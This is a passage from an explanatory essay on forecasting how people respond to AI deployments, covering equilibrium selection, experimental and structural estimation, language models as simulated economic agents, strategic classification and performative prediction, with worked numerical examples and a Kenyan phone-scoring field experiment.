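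Collina and colleagues also define a weaker concept for AI agents that act on people's behalf. In an *adoption equilibrium*, nobody would do better by dropping their agent and doing the job by hand. Here "by hand" means using a simple strategy that in the long run does about as well as the best single fixed choice, so a cleverer strategy might still beat the agent. In the checking game, if writing an invoice by hand costs the worker 8, the worker keeps using the AI as long as checks and fines together cost less than 8 per item, whether the manager audits everything or nothing. The concept can therefore predict that workers will use the tool, but not how carefully. It suits the early period of a deployment, when people have decided whether to use an AI system but have not worked out how to get the most from it. A result that holds under this weaker concept, as the paper's main findings on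 algorithmic pricing do, is more robust because it needs fewer assumptions about the agents.

### More than one equilibrium

Some games have several equilibria even after the analyst has settled on a concept, often because adopting something is more valuable when others do too. Suppose firms that use the same AI system can join a shared log of its known errors. Joining costs 0.6 per item. If a share s of firms has joined, the log reduces the cost of checking an item by 1.5s, from 2 to as little as 0.5. A firm that checks everything and pays for the checking time gains by joining if

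1.5s > 0.6, or s > 0.4

It is a Nash equilibrium for no firm to join, because none wants to join alone, and for every firm to join, because each then saves 0.9 per item and none wants to leave. A share of exactly 40 per cent is also an equilibrium, but it would not last, because a few more members would make joining worthwhile for all the other firms and a few departures would make it no longer worthwhile.

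The payoffs alone do not determine which outcome will occur, but other information can help. If firms react mainly to what they see, the most useful information is the current share of firms in the log. From 35 per cent the log should shrink to nothing, and from 45 per cent it should grow to include everyone. For a new log with no history, the analyst has to consider what firms expect of one another. They may not settle on the outcome that is best for all of them, because a firm that joins alone loses 0.6 per item and may hesitate.

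To allow for that risk, the analyst can ask what a firm would do if it considered every share from zero to one equally likely. Its expected saving would be 0.75, more than the cost of 0.6, so it would join. Global games, which are models where each firm has slightly different information about the payoffs, lead to the same test. If joining cost 0.9, universal membership would still leave every firm 0.6 better off, but this test would predict that nobody joins. Where the two criteria disagree, the analyst needs evidence about expectations, such as firms' stated plans or what happened with similar schemes.

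A player who can commit may determine which equilibrium occurs. Suppose a trade association promises to refund the joining fee if membership stays below 40 per cent. A firm then cannot lose by joining, whatever the others do, so joining becomes a dominant strategy. If firms believe the promise, they all join, and the association never has to pay. Without such a promise, a forecast should give both outcomes, the 40 per cent threshold and the latest membership count.

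## Estimating how strongly people respond

The net effect of a deployment can change sign with the size of people's response. In the insurance example, a single hospital group either bought coding software or did not. Suppose instead that the insurer deals with many separate hospitals of equal size, and that some find the software harder to install than others. Let q₀ be the share that would use it without AI review and q₁ the share that uses it with review. The earlier figures then give the insurer's yearly spending, in millions of dollars:

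without review: 10 + q₀
with review: 7.5 + 3.45q₁

If no hospital would otherwise have the software (q₀ = 0), review saves money only while q₁ is below 72 per cent. At 50 per cent the insurer gains $775,000 a year, and at 90 per cent it loses $605,000. An analyst who gets every payoff right but misestimates q₁ could therefore be wrong about whether review saves money.

Economists often express a response as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in what people do divided by the percentage change in the price or reward that caused it. If a 10 per cent price cut raises software sales by 5 per cent, the elasticity is −0.5.

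### Randomised changes in incentives

The most direct way to measure a response is to change the incentive for people chosen at random, as researchers did in Kenya to learn how hard it is for people to change their phone use. The insurer could pick 100 of its 200 hospitals at random, review only their claims, and compare the two groups' software purchases a year later. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference too large to be luck must come from the review.

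Experiments can also reveal responses that nobody thought to list. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) describes an experiment in which Horton randomly assigned minimum wages to employers on an online job market. Employers hired almost as many people as before, but they chose more experienced workers with higher past earnings, a change that counting only jobs would have missed.

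However, a one-year trial would understate the response to a permanent review, because few hospitals would buy and install new software to get past a review that will soon end. (Lucas's tax credit has the opposite bias, because firms hurry to buy before it expires.) A hundred hospitals may also be too small a market for anyone to develop the software, whereas a national rollout would attract several suppliers.

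Good estimates can also mislead when people use them to design an arrangement unlike any in the data. Agarwal and colleagues cite an attempt at the US Air Force Academy to put cadets into squadrons with the mix of peers that would maximise their performance. The attempt failed because the design did not account for how cadets would form their own peer groups.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes an event changes the incentives of one group and leaves a similar group alone. *Difference-in-differences* compares how much each group changed. Suppose the insurer introduces AI review in one state but not in its neighbour, and an analyst records the share of hospitals that use coding software:

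| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| State with AI review | 5% | 75% |
| State without AI review | 10% | 30% |

The share rose by 70 points in the first state and by 20 points in the second, where hospitals had other reasons to buy. If the first state would also have risen by 20 points without the review, the review caused

(75 − 5) − (30 − 10) = 50 points

The two states do not have to start at the same level, since any constant difference between them cancels out.

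The subtraction can show that a program saved money even though spending rose. If the first state has the claims of the earlier example, the insurer's spending there rises from $10.05 million to $10.09 million. Without the review, 25 per cent of hospitals would have had the software by then and the insurer would have spent $10.25 million, so the review saved about $160,000.

This estimate assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed parallel trends. That assumption often fails for AI adopters. Lee points out that firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns, and that labour shortages or rising wages can prompt the investment. If the insurer chose the first state because hospitals there were already buying software quickly, part of the 50 points comes from that earlier trend. Analysts usually check whether the groups moved together in several earlier years. If they did,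 the assumption is more plausible, though not proven.

The comparison group may also respond. A hospital chain with sites in both states might install the software everywhere. If that accounts for 10 of the 20 points in the second state, the true effect is 60 points rather than 50. If hospitals hear about the review early and buy in advance, the "before" figure already includes some of the response.

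Even a perfect estimate of this kind is reduced-form. The 50 points apply to a program that rejects 30 per cent of unsupported claims, at today's software price. The insurer cannot use them to predict what would happen if it rejected 15 per cent, or if the software became easier to install.

### Structural estimation

Structural estimation works backwards from people's choices to the payoffs that would explain them. The usual model of a choice between options has the same form as the quantal response formula. Let g be a hospital's yearly gain from the software, h a hidden cost such as retraining staff (both in units of $100,000), and β the hospital's sensitivity to money. The chance that it buys is

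1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − h)))

Suppose 27 per cent of hospitals with a gain of $100,000 bought the software, and 73 per cent of those with a gain of $300,000 did. Only β = 1 and h = 2 fit both figures, so hospitals behave as if the software had a hidden cost of $200,000 a year. The analyst can now forecast the effect of a change that has never happened, such as a new version that halves the hidden cost. The share that buys should rise from 27 to 50 per cent in the first group and from 73 to 88 per cent in the second.

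The weakness of this approach is its "as if" assumption. Perhaps many hospitals had not heard of the software, and those with more to gain were more likely to find out about it. That would explain the same purchase rates, but easier installation would then bring in few new buyers, while advertising would bring in many. One partial check is to predict the choices of a group left out of the estimation, and economic models have a mixed record on this test. Researchers accept the risk that the assumption is wrong when they need to predict outcomes under conditions far from those in the data, as in the Freelancer.com estimates of how hiring changes when anyone can produce a good application.

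Structural models can also describe how people combine an AI's advice with their own judgement. In one version, starting from even odds,

log-odds of final judgement = b × log-odds from the AI + c × log-odds from own evidence

Someone who correctly combined the AI's prediction with independent evidence of their own would have b = c = 1, where b is the weight on the AI's prediction and c is the weight on their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues report b = 0.26 and c = 0.87 for professional radiologists, and b = 0.8 and c = 1.6 for the amateurs in their own fact-checking experiment. If the AI gives a probability of 90 per cent and neither person has evidence either way, the radiologist ends up at 64 per cent and the amateur at 85 per cent. If the AI is neutral and each person's own evidence points to 80 per cent, the radiologist ends up at 77 per cent and the amateur at 90 per cent.

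These weights imply different remedies. The radiologists' main problem is that they discount the AI. The abstract of the radiologist study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concludes that unless somebody can correct radiologists' mistakes, the best system gives each case to either a human or the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help. For the amateurs, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting neglect of the AI would raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points from correcting overconfidence. An estimate from one group can therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both do similar tasks.

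### Sufficient statistics

Some questions don't require a full account of behaviour. A *sufficient statistic* is a measured quantity that contains everything about people's behaviour that a particular forecast needs, whatever their motives. The idea is common in tax economics. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, give the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for the best marginal tax rate at a given income:

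(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the weight society puts on extra income for people above that level, a describes how quickly the number of earners falls as income rises above it, and e is the elasticity of taxable income. With G = 0 and a = 1.5, the best rate is 73 per cent if e is 0.25, 57 per cent if it is 0.5, and 40 per cent if it is 1. Using the formula does not require knowing whether people respond by working less or by hiring accountants to reduce their taxable income. But Karten and colleagues object that e and a change when tax rates change, so today's estimates may not apply under a very different tax system.

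Agarwal and colleagues apply the approach to a different design problem, which is choosing the cases an AI should decide by itself and what people should see when they decide the rest. Their statistic is a curve, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. The AI has to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70 per cent of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. Acting alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer automates the cases where this probability exceeds V(x) and leaves the others to people.

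The key assumption is that people react only to the number they see. A displayed rating of 0.7 must have the same effect whether the AI rated all the statements shown with it at 0.7 or rated half at 0.5 and half at 0.9. If this holds, one experiment that shows people every rating is enough to predict accuracy under any policy for automating cases or sharing ratings. There are too many possible policies to test each one, and a full structural model would need stronger assumptions and probably the same data.

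In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with a rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each statement. They earned 35 cents for a correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with accuracy. When the AI's rating showed complete uncertainty, people were right 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the AI. When the rating was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying it.

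Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, then registered the policies they would try next, before testing them on 2,000 new participants. The percentages of correct classifications were:

| Policy | Predicted from first stage | Measured in second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its rating | 75.1 | 74.9 |
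| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without individual ratings | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| People decide everything and see the rating | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad ratings | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| People decide everything without individual ratings | 67.3 | 68.9 |

The policies ranked almost exactly as predicted, but the forecast overstated the value of AI advice to people who make every decision, predicting 6.2 points when the measured value was 3.5. A likely reason is that the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people, which breaks the key assumption. Even so, the method did much better than one that ignores how people react to advice. An analyst using the accuracy of people who saw no individual ratings would have predicted 61 per cent correct for the lowest of the three broad ratings and 74 per cent for the highest. V(x) predicted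 73 and 79 per cent, and the measured figures were 73 and 78.

The experiment also shows that the amount by which people reduce their effort can determine whether more information from the AI makes them more or less accurate. People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. This reduced their accuracy, but by less than the AI's information raised it, so showing people the exact rating was still the best policy for the cases they decided. If effort had fallen more steeply, hiding some of the ratings would have been better. Agarwal and colleagues see an example of this in Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who judged applicants less accurately with the better AI.

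V(x) describes people, so the researchers could also forecast the effect of a better AI without recruiting anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4 per cent of statements correctly with web access. The predicted best combination reaches 86.7 per cent, with people deciding 13.9 per cent of cases instead of 45.5. If people decided every case with the new model's advice, accuracy would be 83.0 per cent. These forecasts assume that people still react to a rating as they did in July 2024. After two more years of using AI, people may be more willing to follow its ratings, in which case the 83.0 per cent figure is too low.

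### Language models as simulated people

The methods so far need people who have faced something like the new incentive. In 2023, Horton proposed asking a language model instead. The researcher describes a situation, gives the model a role and some preferences, and records what it chooses. Horton and colleagues call this simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Language models are trained on published research on behaviour and many examples of people bargaining, shopping and complaining about prices, so their choices may resemble those of real people.

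One of their tests imitates the minimum-wage experiment. They had 43 language models play an employer who must choose between an experienced and an inexperienced dishwasher. A minimum wage of $15 an hour shifted hiring towards the experienced applicant, as it had with real employers. The average experience of the person hired rose by about three months when the prompt gave the typical wage for the job, but by about one month when it did not. The prompt also required the employer to hire somebody, so the simulation could not show whether a minimum wage reduces the number of jobs.

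Horton and colleagues regard such simulations as closer to theory than to evidence, and say the results still need to be confirmed with human subjects. They also warn that a model may repeat a published finding from memory. One of their survey questions describes a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. To check for memorization, they translated the question into ten languages and changed the product, place and event.

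For almost any data set, a researcher who tries enough prompts will find one that fits, but that prompt may fail in a new situation. Suppose people with $20 to share give away between $6 and $9. An instruction to offer a random amount in that range fits perfectly, but it is useless when there is only $5 to share. An instruction to be self-interested but fair might work for both amounts. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) therefore take their candidate prompts from an economic theory, choose the mixture that best fits human data from one game, and check it on other games.

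Manning and Horton start with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. A player who thinks no steps ahead (level 0) asks for 20, one who thinks one step ahead (level 1) asks for 19, and so on. Most of the 108 students in the original study chose 17 or 18, while GPT-4o without special instructions chose 19 in 87 per cent of runs. Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of them describing people who think some number of steps ahead, and used an algorithm to weight the prompts to match the students' choices. Nearly half the weight went to a prompt for someone who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3, and another third to a prompt for someone who varies between levels 0 and 5. The mismatch with the students' choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3, where zero is a perfect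 fit.

The same mixture then predicted students' choices in two variants with different payoffs, cutting the mismatch from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28. Prompts without a relevant theory failed this check. A set of historical figures, in which the algorithm gave 89 per cent of the weight to Julius Caesar, barely fitted even the first game. Ten agents that each always picked one fixed number fitted the first game perfectly but predicted both variants worse than plain GPT-4o did.

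Manning and Horton next kept the mixture fixed and tested it on games they had invented. In four of them, played by 955 people, its error was 53 to 73 per cent lower than plain GPT-4o's. For a broader test, they defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. Because they chose the games at random, they can generalise the average result to the whole family, within a margin of error.

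On average, the simulated players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.48 against a *cognitive hierarchy* model, which is related to level-k, and 1.38 against Nash equilibrium. It was only 1.22 against a uniform guess, which gives every option the same chance. The uniform guess therefore beat the other three, which makes them weak benchmarks for these games. With ten options, a ratio of 1.22 means giving the actual choice a probability of about 12 per cent instead of 10. The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model also favoured the mixture, because that model's one parameter came from older studies of other games, while the mixture's weights came from a game closely related to those in the test.

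Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, tested whether simulated choices can measure the size of a response. They generated choices with a language model, used a small human sample to learn how those choices differed from people's, and estimated the response from the corrected choices. They first tried this on a large survey in which customers chose between delivery options. Adding raw simulated choices to the small human sample made the estimates of demand slightly worse, while adding corrected choices made them considerably better, with only 10 per cent of the human data.

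Their other test used a field experiment that changed an online shop's fast delivery options in some regions. About 17,000 simulated customers chose between the options, and Zhang and colleagues used results from 10 per cent of the regions to learn how much weight to give each simulated choice. For the remaining regions, the method estimated that the share of same-day delivery fell by 0.65 percentage points, give or take 0.10, compared with a fall of 0.60, give or take 0.08, in the full human experiment. The accuracy is impressive, but the weights came from regions where real customers had already faced the change. The result therefore supports using simulated people to make an experiment cheaper, but does not show that they can forecast the response to something nobody has tried.

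*LLM Economist* is more ambitious and tries to design policy in a simulated society. A hundred simulated workers choose how many hours to work, and a planner, also a language model, adjusts the tax rates in seven brackets. The planner waits 128 steps between changes so that the workers can adapt. Karten and colleagues report that its taxes yield higher social welfare than rates from Saez's formula. However, they calculate welfare from the simulated workers, each of whom tries to maximise a payoff formula that the researchers wrote. Census data determine how much the workers can earn, but not how they react to a tax, so the strength of their response is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding. The planner's results also depend on its prompt. It reached 85 per cent of the best attainable welfare when instructed to settle on a good schedule once it had found one, but 63 per cent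 without that instruction.

*LLM Economist* can therefore test how well a planner searches for policies, but a government could not use it to predict how many hours its citizens would work. Comparing the simulated workers with real people whose taxes had changed would be a start, but checking individual behavior does not validate everything that emerges when individuals interact. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) compared simulated depositors with people in a laboratory experiment before using them to study the American bank failures of 2023. The simulation reproduced the order in which the banks failed and showed that the risk of failure rose sharply once enough alarm spread from one bank's depositors to another's. The laboratory comparison supports the simulated depositors' individual decisions to withdraw or stay, but the sharp rise also depends on the simulated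 network between them. Rajan and Ruaño present their work as a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast.

### AI systems without precedent

Every one of these methods carries something over from past experience to the new case:

| Method | Available before deployment? | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised incentives | Only through a pilot | People treat the pilot like the permanent system |
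| Difference-in-differences | No, some places must already have the system | Later adopters respond like earlier ones |
| Structural estimation | Yes | Goals and costs stay the same under the new system |
| Sufficient statistics | Yes | The measured relation, such as V(x), stays the same |
| Simulated people | Yes | A match with people in tested settings extends to the new one |

Unprecedented AI systems make all of these conditions harder to meet at once. As Lee argues, AI capabilities change quickly, and the relation between exposure to AI and what happens to workers will probably change with them. New ways of using AI can also change its effects suddenly, so extending a trend is not enough. People may not use a new capability, since adoption depends on costs, managers' beliefs and how firms reorganise their work. An estimate of how carefully people check single AI ratings is weak evidence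 of how they will supervise an agent that works alone for a day. If researchers wait several years for good data, their study may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

A language model can be given a description of an AI system that does not exist yet and used to simulate how people would respond. Manning and Horton suggest that this makes their simulated agents less vulnerable to the Lucas critique, or perhaps immune to it. Their argument is reasonable for responses that people could work out from a description of the new rules. But much of the response to a new AI system develops as people use it, learn when to trust it and find ways around it, and the model's training text cannot contain that experience before anybody has had it.

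When no method gives a reliable estimate, the analyst can still calculate how strong the response would have to be to change the decision. The insurer's break-even point was 72 per cent of hospitals. If q₁ plausibly lies between 20 and 50 per cent, the review saves money anywhere in that range, and a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If it plausibly lies between 60 and 90 per cent, the insurer could start the review at a few randomly chosen hospitals and commit to keeping it there, so that those hospitals have a reason to respond as they would to a permanent review.

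## Forecasting how people game an automated score

Computer scientists call the problem of anticipating how people will game an automated score *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. An organisation publishes a rule that turns a person's features (recorded facts such as income or the number of calls they make) into a decision. Each person weighs the value of a better decision against the *manipulation cost* of changing their features, and chooses a best response. The organisation wants the rule that makes the fewest errors after everyone has responded, so the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

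People already game the scores that lenders compute from phone use. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg story about a scam artist who spent several months working out one lender's approval patterns with 30 SIM cards, took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. The paper also summarises a proof by Hardt and colleagues that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem. They also showed that it is feasible for some kinds of manipulation cost.

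### The linear case

One of the feasible cases combines a linear rule, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, with costs that rise with the square of the change. Write x₀ for the features a person would have if nothing depended on them, x for the features they choose, β for the weights and α for a fixed amount that everyone receives. The person's payoff is

α + β′x − ½ (x − x₀)′ C (x − x₀)

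where C is a table of manipulation costs. Its diagonal entries are the costs of changing each feature alone, and the other entries record whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. At the best response, a little more change costs exactly what it earns. This gives β = C(x − x₀), or

x = x₀ + C⁻¹β

With a single feature, the change is β/c. If each call a person makes adds 6 cents to a payment (β = 6) and c is 2, they make three extra calls a week, earning 18 cents for trouble equivalent to 9 cents. Doubling β doubles the response, while changing α has no effect on behaviour.

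If everyone could game the score equally easily, a linear rule would still work well. Everyone's score would rise by the same amount, and the organisation could subtract it from α. Gaming does damage when some people find it easier than others, because a high score may then indicate either the quality the organisation wants or a talent for gaming.

A simulation by Björkegren and colleagues shows how much gaming can reduce a score's accuracy. One feature predicts the outcome well but is easy to change, and a random half of the population can change features ten times as easily as the rest. Ordinary regression, which fits the rule to past data, gives this feature a weight of about 3. The difficulty of changing it is set at 1 for half the people, who raise it by 3 and their score by 9. For the other half the difficulty is 0.1, so they raise it by 30 and their score by 90. The rule's average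 squared error is 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people respond. Nearly all of that increase comes from those two changes in score, since (9² + 90²)/2 is about 4,100. A rule fitted to account for the response gives the feature a weight of only 0.29. Its error is higher on the training data, at 7.27, but only 6.86 once people respond.

### A loan cutoff

Many decisions are yes or no, so people gain by reaching a cutoff but not by exceeding it. Suppose the true quality of a bank's applicants is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only those at 0.5 or above repay their loans. An applicant's score equals their quality unless they inflate it, which costs 1 per point, and approval is worth 0.3 to each applicant. Anyone who falls short of the cutoff by up to 0.3 therefore inflates their score to exactly the cutoff, and everyone else leaves theirs alone.

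On past data, a cutoff of 0.5 makes no errors. After deployment, everyone with a quality of 0.2 or more meets it, so 30 per cent of all applicants get loans they will not repay.

The usual remedy is to retrain, which here means choosing the cutoff that best fits the latest data. Suppose the bank considers cutoffs in steps of 0.05. Its data now contain a cluster of applicants at exactly 0.5, most of whom defaulted. A cutoff of 0.55 would reject the whole cluster, along with the 5 per cent of applicants who honestly scored between 0.5 and 0.55, so the bank expects an error rate of 5 per cent. But applicants respond to the new cutoff as well, and the actual rate is 25 per cent. Later rounds go the same way:

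| Cutoff in use | Actual error rate | Expected error rate if the cutoff rises by 0.05 | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30% | 5% | Raise it |
| 0.55 | 25% | 10% | Raise it |
| 0.60 | 20% | 15% | Raise it |
| 0.65 | 15% | 20% | Keep it |

Retraining stops at a cutoff of 0.65 because half of the applicants clustered there are now good borrowers. Rejecting the cluster would create as many errors as it removed, and the higher cutoff would also reject some honest applicants just above the cluster. A cutoff of 0.70 would have reduced errors to 10 per cent, but the bank cannot tell this from its data. Raising the cutoff in smaller steps would also end at 0.65, but would take longer.

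A bank can do better by predicting how applicants will respond before it sets the cutoff. A cutoff of t approves everyone with a quality of at least t − 0.3, so the bank should commit to 0.8. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.8 then inflate their scores, those below 0.5 don't, and the bank makes no errors. Applicants game the score as much as they did with a cutoff of 0.5, at the same total cost, but good borrowers now bear that cost because the rule requires them to look better than they are.

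The bank also has to avoid retraining. With the cutoff at 0.8, nobody scores between 0.5 and 0.8, so every cutoff in that range fits the data perfectly. If the bank's software picked the middle of the range, the cutoff would return to 0.65 and the error rate to 15 per cent.

As in the linear case, differences between applicants make the problem harder. Suppose half of them can inflate their scores as before and the other half cannot, or refuse to. At a cutoff of 0.5, the bank wrongly approves 15 per cent of applicants. At 0.8, it wrongly rejects 15 per cent, all of them honest applicants who would have repaid. Any cutoff in between produces a mix of the two errors that also totals 15 per cent, so choosing among these cutoffs changes who is harmed but not the error rate.

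### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general account of rules that change the data they are meant to fit. Write D(θ) for the data that appear after an organisation deploys the rule θ. In this notation, a rule θ_S has performative stability if

θ_S minimises the average error of θ on D(θ_S)

The *performative optimum* is the rule with the lowest error once everyone has responded to it:

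θ_O minimises the average error of θ on D(θ)

Under the first definition, the analyst compares all rules on the same data, while under the second, the analyst judges each rule on the data it produces. The bank's cutoff of 0.65 is stable but far from optimal. The cutoff of 0.8 makes no errors, so it is both optimal and stable.

An organisation can test whether a rule is stable by retraining on its own records and checking whether it gets the same rule back. Testing whether the rule is optimal is much harder, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains, because the organisation must compare it with every alternative on the data that each alternative would produce. Most of those alternatives have never been used. The bank found 0.8 only because it had a model of its applicants.

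An optimum need not be stable. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges people a higher interest rate when it predicts a high risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Their formal example is a biased coin, but its equations fit this case. Let X be 1 for applicants who look risky and −1 for those who look safe. The bank predicts a default probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference between the groups and ε is the effect of the prediction. The stable rule and the optimum, judged by squared error, are

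θ_S = μ/(1 − ε) and θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε)

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable rule correctly predicts that 62.5 per cent of risky-looking applicants will default. The optimum predicts 66.7 per cent, but only 63.3 per cent default. Its squared error is still slightly lower, because overstating the risk pushes the true probability further from 50 per cent and makes the outcome easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the error measure the analyst picked, and in this case the bank lowers that error by causing some extra defaults.

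If this bank starts with θ = 0.1 and keeps retraining, it moves to 0.12, then 0.124, then 0.1248, and each round closes 80 per cent of the remaining distance to the stable value of 0.125. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this whenever

ε < γ/β

ε limits how far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure, which determines how precisely the data determine the best rule. β limits how abruptly the slope of the error measure changes when the rule or the data change, and is unrelated to the weights in the linear case. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

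All three requirements (a weak enough response, enough curvature and enough smoothness) are necessary. For each one, Perdomo and colleagues found a case where dropping it alone stops retraining from ever settling. They also showed that every stable rule lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L measures how strongly the error depends on the data. So where people respond weakly, an organisation that only retrains will end up close to the best it could do. The theorem does not cover the loan cutoff, because a count of wrong decisions is not smooth. Retraining still settled in that example, but on a rule that got 15 per cent of decisions wrong.

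When people respond strongly to a rule, retraining may cycle between rules. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation with the easily changed feature, the organisation refitted its regression each round to the previous round's data. The feature's weight alternated between about 3 and about 0, and the squared error in use went from 4,198 to 1,491, then 4,215, then 1,488. Each new rule's error on its training data was below 2, so every rule would have looked excellent in testing.

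The organisation does better if it refits its rule to the data from all earlier rounds together. In an appendix that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) added to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the third rule fitted this way has an error of 10.1 and the fourth 8.6. The error eventually settles at 7.19, close to the 6.86 of the rule that anticipates the response.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved a general result of this kind for online algorithms, which update their rule after each new observation. Such an algorithm has "no regret" if its average error exceeds that of the best single rule chosen in hindsight by at most an amount that shrinks to zero over time. If each new person is scored by a rule picked at random from those the algorithm used over T rounds, this random mixture is stable to within the algorithm's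 average regret, however people respond. This holds because the hindsight comparison uses data that the algorithm's own rules produced, which is the same comparison that defines stability. The rest of the proof shows that random sampling error averages out.

The mixture is necessary because a single stable rule may not exist. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above ½, and 1 otherwise. An organisation that retrains on only the latest data will alternate between predicting 0 and 1, and be wrong every time. If it retrains on all past data, its predictions approach ½, which in this case is also the performative optimum. Farina and Perdomo note that even where a single stable rule exists, finding it can be computationally intractable if people respond strongly.

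Earlier theorems also required the data to change smoothly with the rule. This excluded most decisions with a cutoff, such as when a school offers help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold. The new result covers these decisions and makes stability a reasonable forecast for an organisation that keeps all its data, updates often and randomises among its past rules, but the stable outcome may still have a high error rate.

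### Manipulation costs in Kenya

The discussion so far has assumed that manipulation costs are known. Björkegren and colleagues measured them in Nairobi, then ran what they believe was the first real-world test of a rule designed to withstand gaming. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app made weekly payments about the size of a typical Kenyan phone loan.

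In some weeks the app paid people the same regardless of how they used their phones, and in others it paid for one behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The difference in behaviour between the two kinds of week gives the manipulation cost. By the formula β/c, paying one cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, make two more calls or receive one more call. Behaviours that depend on other people, or on a pattern over several days, were generally harder to change. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

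The responses were roughly proportional to the payments, as the formula requires, although people reacted less to deductions than to rewards. The estimates for single behaviours are noisy. For example, the number of texts sent rose by 24.5 for each one-cent increase in the payment rate, with a standard error of 16.1.

In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it "guessed" that the user had some characteristic, such as a high income. Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned people to an ordinary rule, fitted to behaviour in the unpaid weeks, or to an adjusted rule that allowed for gaming, and randomised whether they saw the rule. The ordinary rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule paid 0.54 cents per call and deducted 0.11 cents per text sent and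 a further 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening. People who saw the adjusted rule read that they would lose 1 shilling for every 10 texts and gain 5 for every 10 calls, and could try different amounts on a calculator with sliders.

The typical error in the payments, in dollars, averaged over eight characteristics, was as follows in the August 2026 appendix:

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
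|---|---|---|
| Behaviour from unpaid weeks | 3.66 | 3.73 |
| Predicted if people know the rule | 7.81 | 4.03 |
| Measured, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

(The error is the square root of the average squared difference between what the app paid and what it would have paid with perfect knowledge of the person.)

The model correctly predicted that the adjusted rule would do better when people knew the rule, and it predicted the adjusted rule's error to within 10 cents. But it overestimated how much gaming would increase the ordinary rule's error, predicting $4.15 when the measured increase was $0.98. For that rule, an analyst who ignored gaming and forecast an error of $3.66 would have been more accurate. The model also predicted that the adjusted rule's advantage would be $3.78, but it was $0.51.

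Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the model is sometimes too pessimistic about ordinary rules. They suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, which does not require precise estimates of how much gaming would occur. One source of the pessimism may be the assumed spread in people's gaming ability, which the team had to set partly by judgement. With no spread, the model ranked the disclosed rules about as poorly as a forecast that ignored gaming, and it also did worse when the spread was set too high. The prediction is also sensitive to the cost estimates. The predicted error for the ordinary rule was $5.83 with the preliminary estimates made during the experiment, and the final estimates moved it further from the measured value.

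Showing people the ordinary rule raised error by 23 per cent, but switching to the adjusted rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3 per cent. The two rules did almost equally well when they were hidden. An organisation that has to explain its decisions therefore has more to gain from measuring manipulation costs than one that can keep its rule secret.

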